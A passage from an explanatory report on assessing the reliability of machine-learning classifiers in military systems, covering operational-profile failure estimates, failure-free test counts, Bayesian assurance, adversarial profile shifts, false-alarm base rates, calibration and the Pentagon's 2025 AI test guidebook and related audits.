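The team estimates the weights using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill over every recorded input and adds the hills together. The sum is high where many recorded inputs lie close together, so the cells there get large weights. The recordings need no labels, so they can come from earlier missions or simulations.

To estimate the error share in a cell, software draws random inputs from inside it and counts the wrong answers. Robustness here means the share of inputs in a small region that get the right answer, whereas the CERScore is a distance and does not use the true label.

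An early paper on the method, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, gives the formula for the bound. With V for the variance of an estimate, meaning the square of its standard error:

V[λ] = the sum over all cells of (e²·V[w] + w²·V[e] + V[w]·V[e])

upper bound = λ + z·√V[λ]

The value of z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and 1.96 for 97.5 percent.

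In the three-cell example, with 10,000 random inputs tested in each cell and the weights known exactly, the 95 percent bound on the first total is 0.0031. If each weight instead has a standard error of 0.02, the bound rises to 0.0045, and about 98 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about how common smoke is. Testing more inputs would therefore hardly lower the bound, but better data on how often smoke occurs on the battlefield would lower it.

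The formula treats all the estimates as independent, although the weights cannot be independent because they have to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify in practice, but they keep it because it makes the arithmetic manageable.

### Results on test data

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial datasets with two features each, and then on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

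| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Error share averaged over cells, ignoring the profile | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main two-feature example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Artificial, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

In the main example, the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square that holds the data, where inputs are also most common. Weighting by the profile therefore gives a higher estimate than the plain average.

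The gap between the first and last columns is more troubling. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample from the profile. If so, the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability, and the two should agree apart from sampling error. For the sparse data they differ almost tenfold. A small test set may explain part of this, but the method can also miss errors. When no recorded input falls in a cell, its correct label is unknown, so the software uses the majority vote of the classifier's own answers as the label. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there.

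The upper bounds in these results also look too low. For the main example, the table lists an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 percent bound of 0.004899. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give a bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound matches adding 1.96 times the variance itself. The variance column may hold standard errors under the wrong heading, but if it doesn't, the printed bound is little more than half what it should be.

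The researchers changed their approach to images between versions. At first they compressed each picture into a few numbers, ranked the cells by weight and tested only those with the highest weights (170,000 cells for the MNIST digits and 23,000 for the CIFAR-10 photographs). Later they drew regions around recorded pictures, sampled the regions at random and weighted the results. Dong and colleagues report failure probabilities of 0.000474 for MNIST and 0.3152 for CIFAR-10.

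The estimate for the photographs is about a third higher than before. For the digits, the estimate fell by a factor of 77, from somewhat above the ordinary test error to about a fiftieth of it. No confidence bound in either version covers a disagreement this large, because each bound assumes its method is correct. An official who has to formally accept a risk would need to know why the two figures for the digits differ before using either.

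### The two vehicles

The study simulated a BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater robot, in a virtual copy of a laboratory wave tank. The robot had to follow a route, recognise and inspect objects, keep a safe distance from them and dock itself. A wrong classification could cause erratic steering, a collision or a failed inspection. The team trained the detector, a widely used network called YOLOv3, on pictures from a larger simulated pool so that it would not just learn what the tank looked like.

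An earlier draft of the paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), gives the detector's average precision on test pictures. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. A detection counts only if the box the detector draws overlaps the true box enough, and the table gives results for two degrees of overlap.

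| Object | At least 50% overlap | At least 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.768 |
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.725 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.337 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.425 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.603 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.579 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.573 |

The docking cage scores well in the first column but worst in the second. The detector usually detects the cage but often locates it inaccurately, which matters because the vehicle has to steer into it. The failure probability would not reflect this problem because it covers only whether the detector identifies an object correctly when it first appears. The researchers list location, timing and tracking as separate functions that each need a measure, and leave them for later work.

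To estimate λ, they compressed each picture from 196,608 numbers to eight, fitted a profile to the compressed pictures, and tested random regions around the originals. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting made little difference. The researchers plotted the estimate and its bound against the number of regions tested, but printed no values. They also had no target to compare them with, because a component's target has to come from one for the whole system. They suggested basing the system's target on human divers' error rates, which few people have recorded.

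The 2023 paper adds a physical ground vehicle, so the method is no longer tested only in simulation. It reports the precision of both vehicles' detectors but again shows the failure probability only as a curve. The two trials show that a team can run the whole procedure on a robot's detector, but they do not test whether the estimate is right. That would require running the vehicles long enough to count their actual errors and compare them with the estimate.

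A disclaimer in the draft adds that the work does not represent the Ministry of Defence's views or policy.

### What the method takes for granted

The profile is the hardest thing to obtain. Developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of each kind of training picture so that the model learns them all, so the collection does not show how often each kind occurs in use. Recordings from earlier missions are better evidence for a vehicle that inspects the same pipelines every year, but a weapon may be used in a war for which no recordings exist.

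Another difficulty is that each cell needs a single correct label. The method relies on the observation that, in image collections, pictures with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart. In the main two-feature example, the closest such pair was 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made each cell 0.004 wide. Assuming a minimum distance is reasonable for pipes and oil barrels but doubtful for protected persons. A soldier raising a rifle and one laying it down to surrender can look almost the same in a single frame, so even a very small cell could contain both and have no single correct label.

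The method also assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. Real pictures vary with light, angle and dirt on the lens, and these variations do not resemble random changes to pixels. Zhao warns that a small distance between two inputs does not prove that they represent the same task, and wants evidence of how often each variation occurs in use.

The number of cells is also a problem. The main example had 250 steps along each of two features, which makes 62,500 cells. With eight features there would be about 15 quintillion, and for the underwater vehicle's raw pictures the count would have more than 470,000 digits.

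Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest testing only the heaviest cells, until they cover perhaps 99 percent of expected use. A cautious team would assume that the classifier always fails in the remaining 1 percent, but then λ cannot be lower than 0.01. If the team instead assumes that the untested cells are like the tested ones, it can claim a much lower figure, but this assumption is weakest for rare cells, which produced most of the errors in the smoke example. The later version, which draws regions around recorded pictures, has a similar weakness, since a new kind of ambulance that nobody has photographed will not be in any of them.

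### How many tests without a failure

The run of failure-free trials is a much simpler method. The team draws test inputs at random from the profile, runs the classifier on them and counts the failures, without using cells or searching inside them.

The rule that a claim of *p* takes about 3/*p* such trials follows from one condition. At 95 percent confidence, a component whose failure probability is exactly *p* may get through all *n* tests at most 5 percent of the time:

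(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For 99 percent confidence, *n* is about 4.6/*p*.

The last column of the table assumes that the weapon meets one new, independent case every ten minutes, day and night.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed, all without a failure | Time needed |
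|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| Below 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 57 years |

A programme could carry out the testing in the second row. Field trials could not cover the third, and a simulator that runs three million cases overnight only helps if the classifier fails as often on simulated images as on real ones.

The rule also often rejects good components. A classifier that actually fails once in 2,000 inputs fails half as often as the claim in the second row allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. For one that fails once in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A company confident in its product should therefore prefer a longer test that allows some failures. With one failure allowed, the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 tests. The stop-sign example allows up to 148 misses in 100,000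 pictures. By the same reasoning, such a result would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the recogniser misses fewer than 0.17 percent of signs.

The programme has to set the number of tests and of permitted failures before testing starts. If a supplier can keep testing until the results are good enough, bad components will pass more than 5 percent of the time.

Tests chosen to provoke failures, like the searches for a crash, do not count towards the total without adjustment, but they find a known fault in far fewer runs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a bug that appears in 1 percent of runs and takes 458 runs to catch with 99 percent confidence. A targeted test that raises the rate to 30 percent needs only 13 runs. Zhao compares targeted testing to driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to whatever the pupil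 does badly, and testing in expected use to a driving examination.

A team can combine them if it corrects for the difference. In the three-cell example, 2,995 random tests would include only about 150 in smoke. The team could instead run 2,000 tests in smoke, measure the error share there precisely, and multiply it by smoke's weight of 0.05. Nearly all programmes probably already have a collection of test cases that does not follow the profile, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers techniques for this situation.

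The assumption that tests are independent is another weak point. Counting only the first frame of each object helps, but ten medics photographed in the same street on the same morning are still not ten independent tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of isolated ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides a theorem that assessors can use to check how much doubts about independence weaken a claim.

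### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Running three million tests is far from feasible, so assessors look for other evidence to make up the difference. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that a classifier meets its design target. Many detailed sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general form of this problem and notes earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

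When no test fails, the calculation is short. Let *a* be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure probability is no higher than a strict target *t*, and let *p* be the weaker claim that the programme wants to make. After *n* tests without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor can justify is:

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With a target of 1 in 100,000 and a claim of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident reaches 95 percent after about 755 tests. One who starts at 50 percent needs about 2,970, nearly the same number as the simple rule requires.

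The first assessor's opinion has therefore replaced about 2,200 tests. That opinion would have to be based on evidence such as the quality of the development work, which the US level-of-rigour tasks record. The formula gives the number of tests those tasks would save, but someone still has to decide whether completing them justifies 90 percent confidence. For learned components, nobody has the failure records needed to check that judgement.

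A single failure can undo much of this. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, imagine a driverless car's safety monitor that has a target of about one failure in nine billion decisions. The assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor meets the target. The monitor then runs without failure until that confidence reaches 95 percent, but fails on the next decision.

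Whether the assessor can regain 95 percent confidence after a failure depends on what the log records. If it records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes is enough. If it also records whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, further successes may never be enough. This can happen when the assessor has no evidence about how rare each kind of error is in a good monitor. A good monitor might practically never make the kind of error that occurred, in which case the one failure would be very strong evidence that this monitor is not good. Recovery becomes possible again if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error.

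The vaguer log therefore leads to the more favourable conclusion, and Salako and Muhammad warn that this conclusion can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor is cautious. The imaginary weapon's log should record whether each error was a missed protected person or a needless hold, although a supplier has some reason to prefer a log that leaves this out.

### An enemy who changes the profile

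A profile describes use by people who are not trying to make the system fail. Zhao therefore separates reliability, which means performing the required service under stated conditions, from security, which means protection against hostile action and needs its own analysis. That division works for a customer-service program but is harder to apply to a weapon, because a weapon's stated conditions include an enemy.

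The enemy need not know anything about the classifier. Armies lay smoke to hide their movements, and if they lay more of it, the weapon's profile shifts from the first set of weights in the three-cell example to something like the second. The effect of such a shift has a limit, provided that the error share in each cell stays the same. The new failure probability can be no higher than the old one multiplied by the largest ratio of a new weight to an old one:

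new λ ≤ old λ × the largest value of (new w / old w)

The weight of smoke rises from 0.05 to 0.30, a ratio of 6. A claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 under the first profile therefore supports only a claim of at most 6 in 1,000 under the second. If the enemy fills the whole battlefield with smoke, the ratio is 20 and the claim weakens to 1 in 50. If the first profile left out a situation, that situation's weight was zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

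An enemy who knows the classifier can cause more errors. The error share of 0.05 in smoke is an average over random inputs in that cell. An enemy with a copy of the model can search for the inputs it gets wrong and produce only those, using paint or a sticker, so that the share approaches 1. Against such an opponent, the distance to the nearest error is more informative than the proportion of errors. The enemy can also choose which error to cause. Fighters who want the weapon to hold fire will try to look like medics, and if a programme counts only missed protected persons as failures, its failure probability would not include the errors this attack causes.

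In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste effort on misleading inputs that rarely occur in practice, and should look for the ones that users are likely to meet. This is sound advice for pipeline inspection, but a weapons programme that followed it would leave the rare errors in place for an enemy to find.

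Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile during operation, from the pictures the system takes, and adding a detector for sudden changes. Re-estimation would suit a slow drift, such as the sea growing murkier over a season, and would also show a commander that smoke has become six times as common. But the detector needs some pictures from the new profile before it can detect a change, and for a weapon each of these may be an engagement. The new weights are also estimated from unlabelled pictures, so they cannot show that the error share inside a cell has risen.

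A programme can prepare for part of this before release by replacing the single profile with a set or range of plausible ones, as Zhao proposes for cases where nobody can defend exact frequencies. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, derives such ranges from a log of past use. In a standard version of that calculation, a situation that occurs *m* times among *M* logged cases gets a weight between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* sets the degree of caution. With *s* at 2, a log of 20 engagements without smoke gives smoke a weight between 0 and 0.09, so the log does not justify leaving smoke out.

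These ranges narrow as the log grows, which is appropriate only if the pattern of use is stable. An opponent can change tactics quickly, so the upper limit for hostile conditions has to come from intelligence about what the enemy could do. The release documents could then give the error rate for every cell, along with the totals for the expected and the worst plausible profiles. A commander who sees smoke ahead could look up the error rate for smoke, 1 in 20, and decide whether to switch the weapon off.

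## Testing target recognition under the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

A commander can look up a component's error rate in smoke only if somebody has tested it in smoke. For American weapons, that is largely the job of developmental testers, the contractor and government teams who test a system while its design can still change. Operational testers later judge the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers guidance on machine learning. It sets no pass marks, but its advice covers every stage from the first training pictures to the evidence that certifiers need.

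Suppose a drone carries a camera and a recogniser for detecting enemy armoured vehicles. The recogniser draws a box around each object it classifies as one and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. An operator looks at the boxes and decides whether to attack. A positive here is a target, whereas for the protected-person classifier it was someone the weapon had to spare. A false alarm can therefore lead the operator to attack an ambulance, while a miss leaves an enemy tank in action.

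### Checking the pictures

DoDI 5000.61, a Department of Defense instruction on models and simulations, requires training and test data to go through verification, validation and accreditation. Accreditation is formal approval for a stated use. The department distinguishes verification from validation roughly as follows, with details added here for the recogniser.

| | To verify the data, check that | To validate them, check that |
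|---|---|---|
| Labels | Every "tank" label is right | The labels record what the mission needs, such as which vehicles are ambulances |
| Quantity | There are enough pictures to train a model | The pictures cover all the intended places and conditions |
| Statistics | The data are free from tampering and unwanted bias | Each kind of object is as common as in real use |

The labels used in a test determine which harms it can reveal. If the only labels are "armoured vehicle" and "other", an ambulance and a rock are both labelled "other", so no score computed from those labels can show how often the recogniser mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles.

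The department also warns of "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes that aren't there because too many of its training pictures contained one. A target recogniser could make the same mistake with tanks. But matching the frequencies of real use causes a different problem when targets are rare. If one object in 1,000 is a target, a representative sample of 10,000 objects contains about ten targets, far too few to measure recall. The guidebook says that representative data may be counterproductive for missions that depend on rare events. A team can collect extra targets for the test if it then corrects the results for their true frequency.

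Simulated pictures can supply some of the missing targets. The department suggests checking them with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If simulated and real pictures vary in very different ways, the simulator probably has a flaw. A match is weaker evidence that the simulator is sound, because nobody knows in advance which details the model will use.

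The Pentagon recommends judging whether enough suitable data exist before a programme compares alternative designs. When the guidebook appeared, however, the department had no official procedure for accrediting ML data, even though testers had a duty to help with accreditation.

### Keeping test pictures out of training

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing. The Department of Defense recommends that testers help split the data and expects them to insist on approving any data reserved for independent tests.

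Consecutive frames of drone video are nearly identical, so splitting them at random between training and test sets puts near-copies of the training pictures into the test set. The recogniser can then score well by memorising a particular tank beside a particular barn. Splitting by flight, location and individual vehicle prevents this.

A test set can also differ too much from the training set. If every training picture shows desert and every test picture shows snow, a poor result indicates little beyond the lack of snow in the training set. The guidebook lists some measures of similarity, such as how many combinations of conditions two datasets share, but describes them as research topics. It relies mostly on experts to judge whether the data suit the intended operation.

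Testers also need access to the training data. The supplier may own the training pictures, and standard contract wording on "data" may not cover them. Without access, an independent team cannot check whether the training and test sets contain pictures from the same flights or copies of the same frames, and must rely on the supplier's assurance that the sets are separate.

### Why most alarms can be false

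Suppose the recogniser passes its component test with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Half the objects in the test are targets, so 99 percent of its alarms are for real targets.

In use, the camera passes over 100,000 objects, and only 100 are targets. The recogniser finds 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects, which makes 999. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9 percent. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the share of objects that are targets:

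precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The recogniser is the same in every row. In the last row its accuracy is 99 percent, slightly below the 99.9 percent that a recogniser would score if it never reported a target.

If the drone surveys 20,000 objects an hour, the operator gets about 219 alarms, of which 19 are real. At 15 seconds each, checking them takes 55 minutes of every hour. Few people could do that carefully for a whole shift, so if a safety argument relies on the operator to catch every false alarm, it should be backed by evidence from tests with this many alarms.

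If a second sensor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to agree would make 90 percent of alarms real but lower recall to 90 percent. However, a good decoy or a tractor with a hot engine may fool both sensors. For the first sensor alone to make 90 percent of alarms real without losing recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,500. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require testing it on about 28,000 independent objects that are not targets, without a single false alarm.

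The Department of Defense gives the related example of a chemical-attack detector whose maker is rewarded for a high detection rate. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The department therefore wants testers to find out what the developers optimised and what the contract rewards. It suggests training several versions with different penalties, so that commanders can see how many extra misses they would have to accept for fewer false alarms. This comparison informs the choice of model and threshold, and may show that the contract rewards the wrong thing.

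The F1 score that the Potsdam researchers used does not settle the choice. The recogniser's F1 is 0.97 on the balanced test and 0.16 in use. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but the department says they are not equally important in most real missions. A requirement to detect targets "as well as humans" does not help much either, because it does not specify whether the recogniser must match the average person or the best one, and on an ordinary day or a good one.

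### What average precision counts

Developers of object detectors usually report average precision, the score that the British team used for its underwater vehicle. To calculate it, they first decide whether each box is in the right place:

overlap = area shared by the drawn box and the true box / total area the two boxes cover

A box counts as correct if the overlap reaches a set value, often 0.5. The developers then go through all the boxes from most to least confident, recording the precision so far at each correct one. In its simplest form, average precision is the sum of those precision values divided by the number of real targets.

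Suppose a test contains five tanks and the recogniser draws seven boxes.

| Rank by confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Precision so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.75 | | | 0.57 |

The recogniser never finds the fifth tank, so that tank adds zero to the sum. Average precision is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0) / 5, or 0.66.

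The score is 0.66 whether the false box at rank 3 surrounds a rock or an ambulance full of patients. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks real targets above other objects, regardless of what those objects are.

Average precision also depends on how many harmless objects the test contains. If each false box above were replaced by ten, the score would fall to 0.47. The score also summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, although the drone will run at only one. It is useful for choosing between designs early in development. For decisions about harm, the team needs the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, measured separately for ambulances, buses and other objects that nobody may attack.

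### Snow, distance and camouflage nets

Averages hide weak conditions too. Suppose the 95 percent recall comes from 1,000 tanks, divided as follows.

| Condition | Tanks in the test | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, open ground | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Rain or fog | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| Woodland | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Camouflage nets | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

An enemy who learns of the drone will put nets on all its tanks. Recall then drops to about half, though the test included so few netted tanks that the true figure could be from about 38 to 67 percent. The false-alarm rate also needs a table like this, because farm machinery in the background is more likely to cause false alarms than an empty field.

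Conditions also combine, so four kinds of weather, four distances, five backgrounds and three levels of camouflage make 240 combinations. A well-chosen set of 20 combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as fog with woodland, but could miss a failure that occurs only when fog, woodland and long range are all present.

Testers could interpolate to fill such gaps for an ordinary gun, but not for a model whose outputs may differ greatly for similar inputs. The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers measure the average with planned tests across the conditions, and look for the worst case by searching for failures, as in the driving game.

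Testers can also use metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and compare the two outputs. For example, dimming a picture slightly should not change the recogniser's label from "bus" to "tank", and a tester can check this without knowing what the object really is. The check finds only inconsistency, so a recogniser that labels a bus as a tank in both pictures passes.

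These results help set the limits on use. A programme could collect more pictures of netted tanks and retrain the recogniser, or tell commanders not to rely on it where the enemy uses nets.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

The operator also sees a confidence score beside each box. A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, so that 80 percent of the boxes marked 0.8 contain targets. The guidebook discusses calibration in people, meaning whether an operator relies on a system as much as its performance warrants. Misleading confidence scores make it harder for operators to judge how much to rely on the system.

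A common measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. With *n* for the number of boxes in a group and *N* for the total:

calibration error = the sum over groups of (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
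| 0.95 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.14. The gap is widest in the top group, which an operator is most likely to trust.

Calibration also suffers when targets are rarer in use than in the test. Suppose a confidence of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, was exactly right in a test where half the objects were targets. If only one object in 1,000 is a target in use, and targets and other objects look as they did in the test, the odds fall by a factor of 999 to about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 9 percent. A programme can correct for this if it knows how common targets are. Low calibration error is not enough, however, because a recogniser that gave every object a confidence of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated in this setting but could not tell targets from other objects.

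Confidence is least dependable for objects unlike anything in the training data, because a classifier that knows only tanks and trucks may confidently assign a new kind of ambulance to one of them. A separate check can measure how far an object lies from familiar examples. For features that vary independently, one such measure is:

d² = the sum over features of [(value − average) / standard deviation]²

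Suppose familiar vehicles average 7 metres in length and 60 °C at the engine, with standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 10 °C. A vehicle of 8.5 metres and 70 °C has a d² of 9 + 1, or 10. If both features follow a normal distribution, only 5 percent of familiar vehicles exceed 5.99, so the system flags this one. An unfamiliar ambulance with an ordinary length and engine temperature would not be flagged. Real systems use hundreds of features from inside the network, and the full formula, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for features that vary together, but these systems can still miss an unfamiliar object whose features have ordinary values.

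To test the check, a team can leave one type of vehicle out of training and see whether the system flags it. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rarity of unfamiliar objects also affects how many flags are right. If the check flags 90 percent of unfamiliar objects and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2 percent of its flags are right. An operator will soon ignore a warning that is wrong so often, so the team has to decide what a flag should do. Perhaps it should only withhold the confidence score and ask for another view.

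### What simulation and proof can add

No test range can provide every combination of weather, distance and camouflage, so the Department of Defense recommends using simulation to explore thousands of cases and live tests to check a selection of them. The most faithful simulation runs the actual software in real time on images from a model of the drone's camera, and simpler simulations may miss important failures.

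A target recogniser may respond to details a person would never notice, such as the texture of simulated grass. A simulator that the Pentagon has already approved for testing ordinary weapons therefore needs new approval for testing ML, and the guidebook acknowledges that it may not get it. The guidebook also reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office considers current simulations not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI.

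A team could photograph 200 vehicles on a range, rebuild the same scenes in the simulator, and compare the recogniser's answers picture by picture. Comparing only the totals could hide errors in the simulator, because the recogniser might miss ten tanks in the photographs and ten different tanks in the simulated scenes. Good agreement supports using the simulator for similar conditions, but is little evidence about snow if all 200 photographs show summer. The result helps determine which live tests to run next and how far anyone may rely on simulated ones.

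The guidebook's main recommendations include formal methods, or mathematical proofs, but the department describes applying them to ML as largely a research area. A tool called Neurify has proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, whereas vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the drone's computer rounds its numbers.

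Formal proof is better suited to the ordinary code around the recogniser. Engineers could prove that the software never swaps the coordinates of two boxes, or that it never sends an attack command without the operator's approval. Such a proof can justify dropping some tests of that code, but the team still needs to photograph just as many netted tanks.

### From component to weapon

The Department of Defense advises testing the recogniser alone before integrating it in stages, first in a simulated drone, then with real hardware, then in a prototype. A dirty lens, a video delay or a software update can cause a component that passed its own test to fail. If the developers retrain it to fix such a problem, they have to repeat the component tests. If they add runtime assurance, a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, they also have to test the monitor and the switch.

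The guidebook asks each programme to keep a table that links its tests to its decisions. For the recogniser, it might look like this.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Whether enough suitable pictures exist | Whether learned recognition is feasible at all |
| Error rates by condition, on independent data | Whether the model is ready to go into the drone |
| Performance of drone, recogniser and operator together | Whether operational testing can begin, and whether service members may take part |
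| Operational test results and a plan for monitoring | Whether to field the drone |
| Changes in inputs or errors after fielding | Whether to retrain, retest or restrict it |

Several certifiers use the same evidence. Safety officials need to know how well the data cover real use and how the recogniser behaves in the worst case. Reviewers under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, look at the risk of attacking something by mistake. The guidebook is inconsistent about which programmes need that review. Some passages tie it to autonomous weapons, but another requires it for every programme with ML. The drone in this example might not need it under the first reading, because an operator approves each attack.

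The guidebook sets no numerical threshold for any of these decisions. The department wants testers to help set minimum levels of performance for each mission. This is reasonable because a scout and a bomber need different levels of recall, but it also lets a programme choose a level its recogniser already meets.

### Left for later editions

The Department of Defense plans to cover generative AI, which produces text or images, in future releases of the guidebook. Testing generative AI is harder to plan because people use the models for tasks they were not trained to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for as well as how well it does a given task. The department describes this kind of testing as in its infancy. Future releases are also to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, more fully, and autonomous systems are to have their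 own guidebook.

More important for a safety authority, the guidebook also postpones a more detailed discussion of testers' role in risk management and safety engineering to a later edition, along with more on accrediting data and models. The 2025 edition does cover their part in describing risk. For safety engineering, it refers readers to MIL-STD-882E, which has no method for turning a recogniser's false-alarm rate into the probability of a mishap.

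### Starting from a claim

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Pentagon's AI office and two outside research organisations, could supply part of the missing link. It begins with what people need to believe about a system before they use it. The main claim is always that the system will do its job, within its stated scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. Developers break this into smaller claims, collect evidence for each, and submit the argument for acceptance. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at intervals or after a major change.

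For the drone, one smaller claim might be that in daylight, within two kilometres, the recogniser marks no more than one ambulance in 1,000 as a target. The 95 percent recall and the average precision are irrelevant to that claim. A reviewer would see from the claim that the team needs a test with about 3,000 independent views of ambulances and no errors, or more views if it allows some errors. The guidebook's tests could produce this evidence, but a team that starts with the tests instead of the claim may not notice that nobody labelled the ambulances.

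Kapusta and colleagues also want one argument to cover safety, security, performance and law. In their example, a robot passes a mechanical safety review and an ordinary hacking test, but neither team has checked whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. Under a shared claim about safe movement, someone would have to check for this.

The framework prescribes no acceptable level of risk, no test method and no reviewer. Developers write the rules that others will use to judge their case. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough and accept the argument, so a lenient panel can assure a poor recogniser. The framework also defines harm more broadly than MIL-STD-882E, to include damage to the mission. A missed tank and a bombed ambulance therefore both count as harms, but a programme still has to distinguish between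 them when it sets limits. The claims make a weak argument easier to spot if an independent reviewer reads it.

### Advice that programmes may ignore

*Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the binding rules on weapons testing with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The rules for the two acquisition routes that take most of the money fell short of these practices. GAO excluded guidance, such as the ML guidebook, because programmes need not follow it.

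The audit barely covers AI, but its findings are directly relevant to the recogniser. Officials at nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice when drawing up their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers described cases in which getting data and models from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation. Testers who join after the contract is signed may have no right to the training pictures, in which case they cannot follow the guidebook's first recommendation.

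The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for test plans to include agreements on regular user feedback. The drone's users are the operators who would have to check 219 alarms an hour.

The department was drafting rules that would involve testers in writing requirements and contracts, but in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense also ordered a reduction in test oversight. The office that oversees operational testing had already lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes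 on its list. Some of the remaining staff had to take on programmes in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

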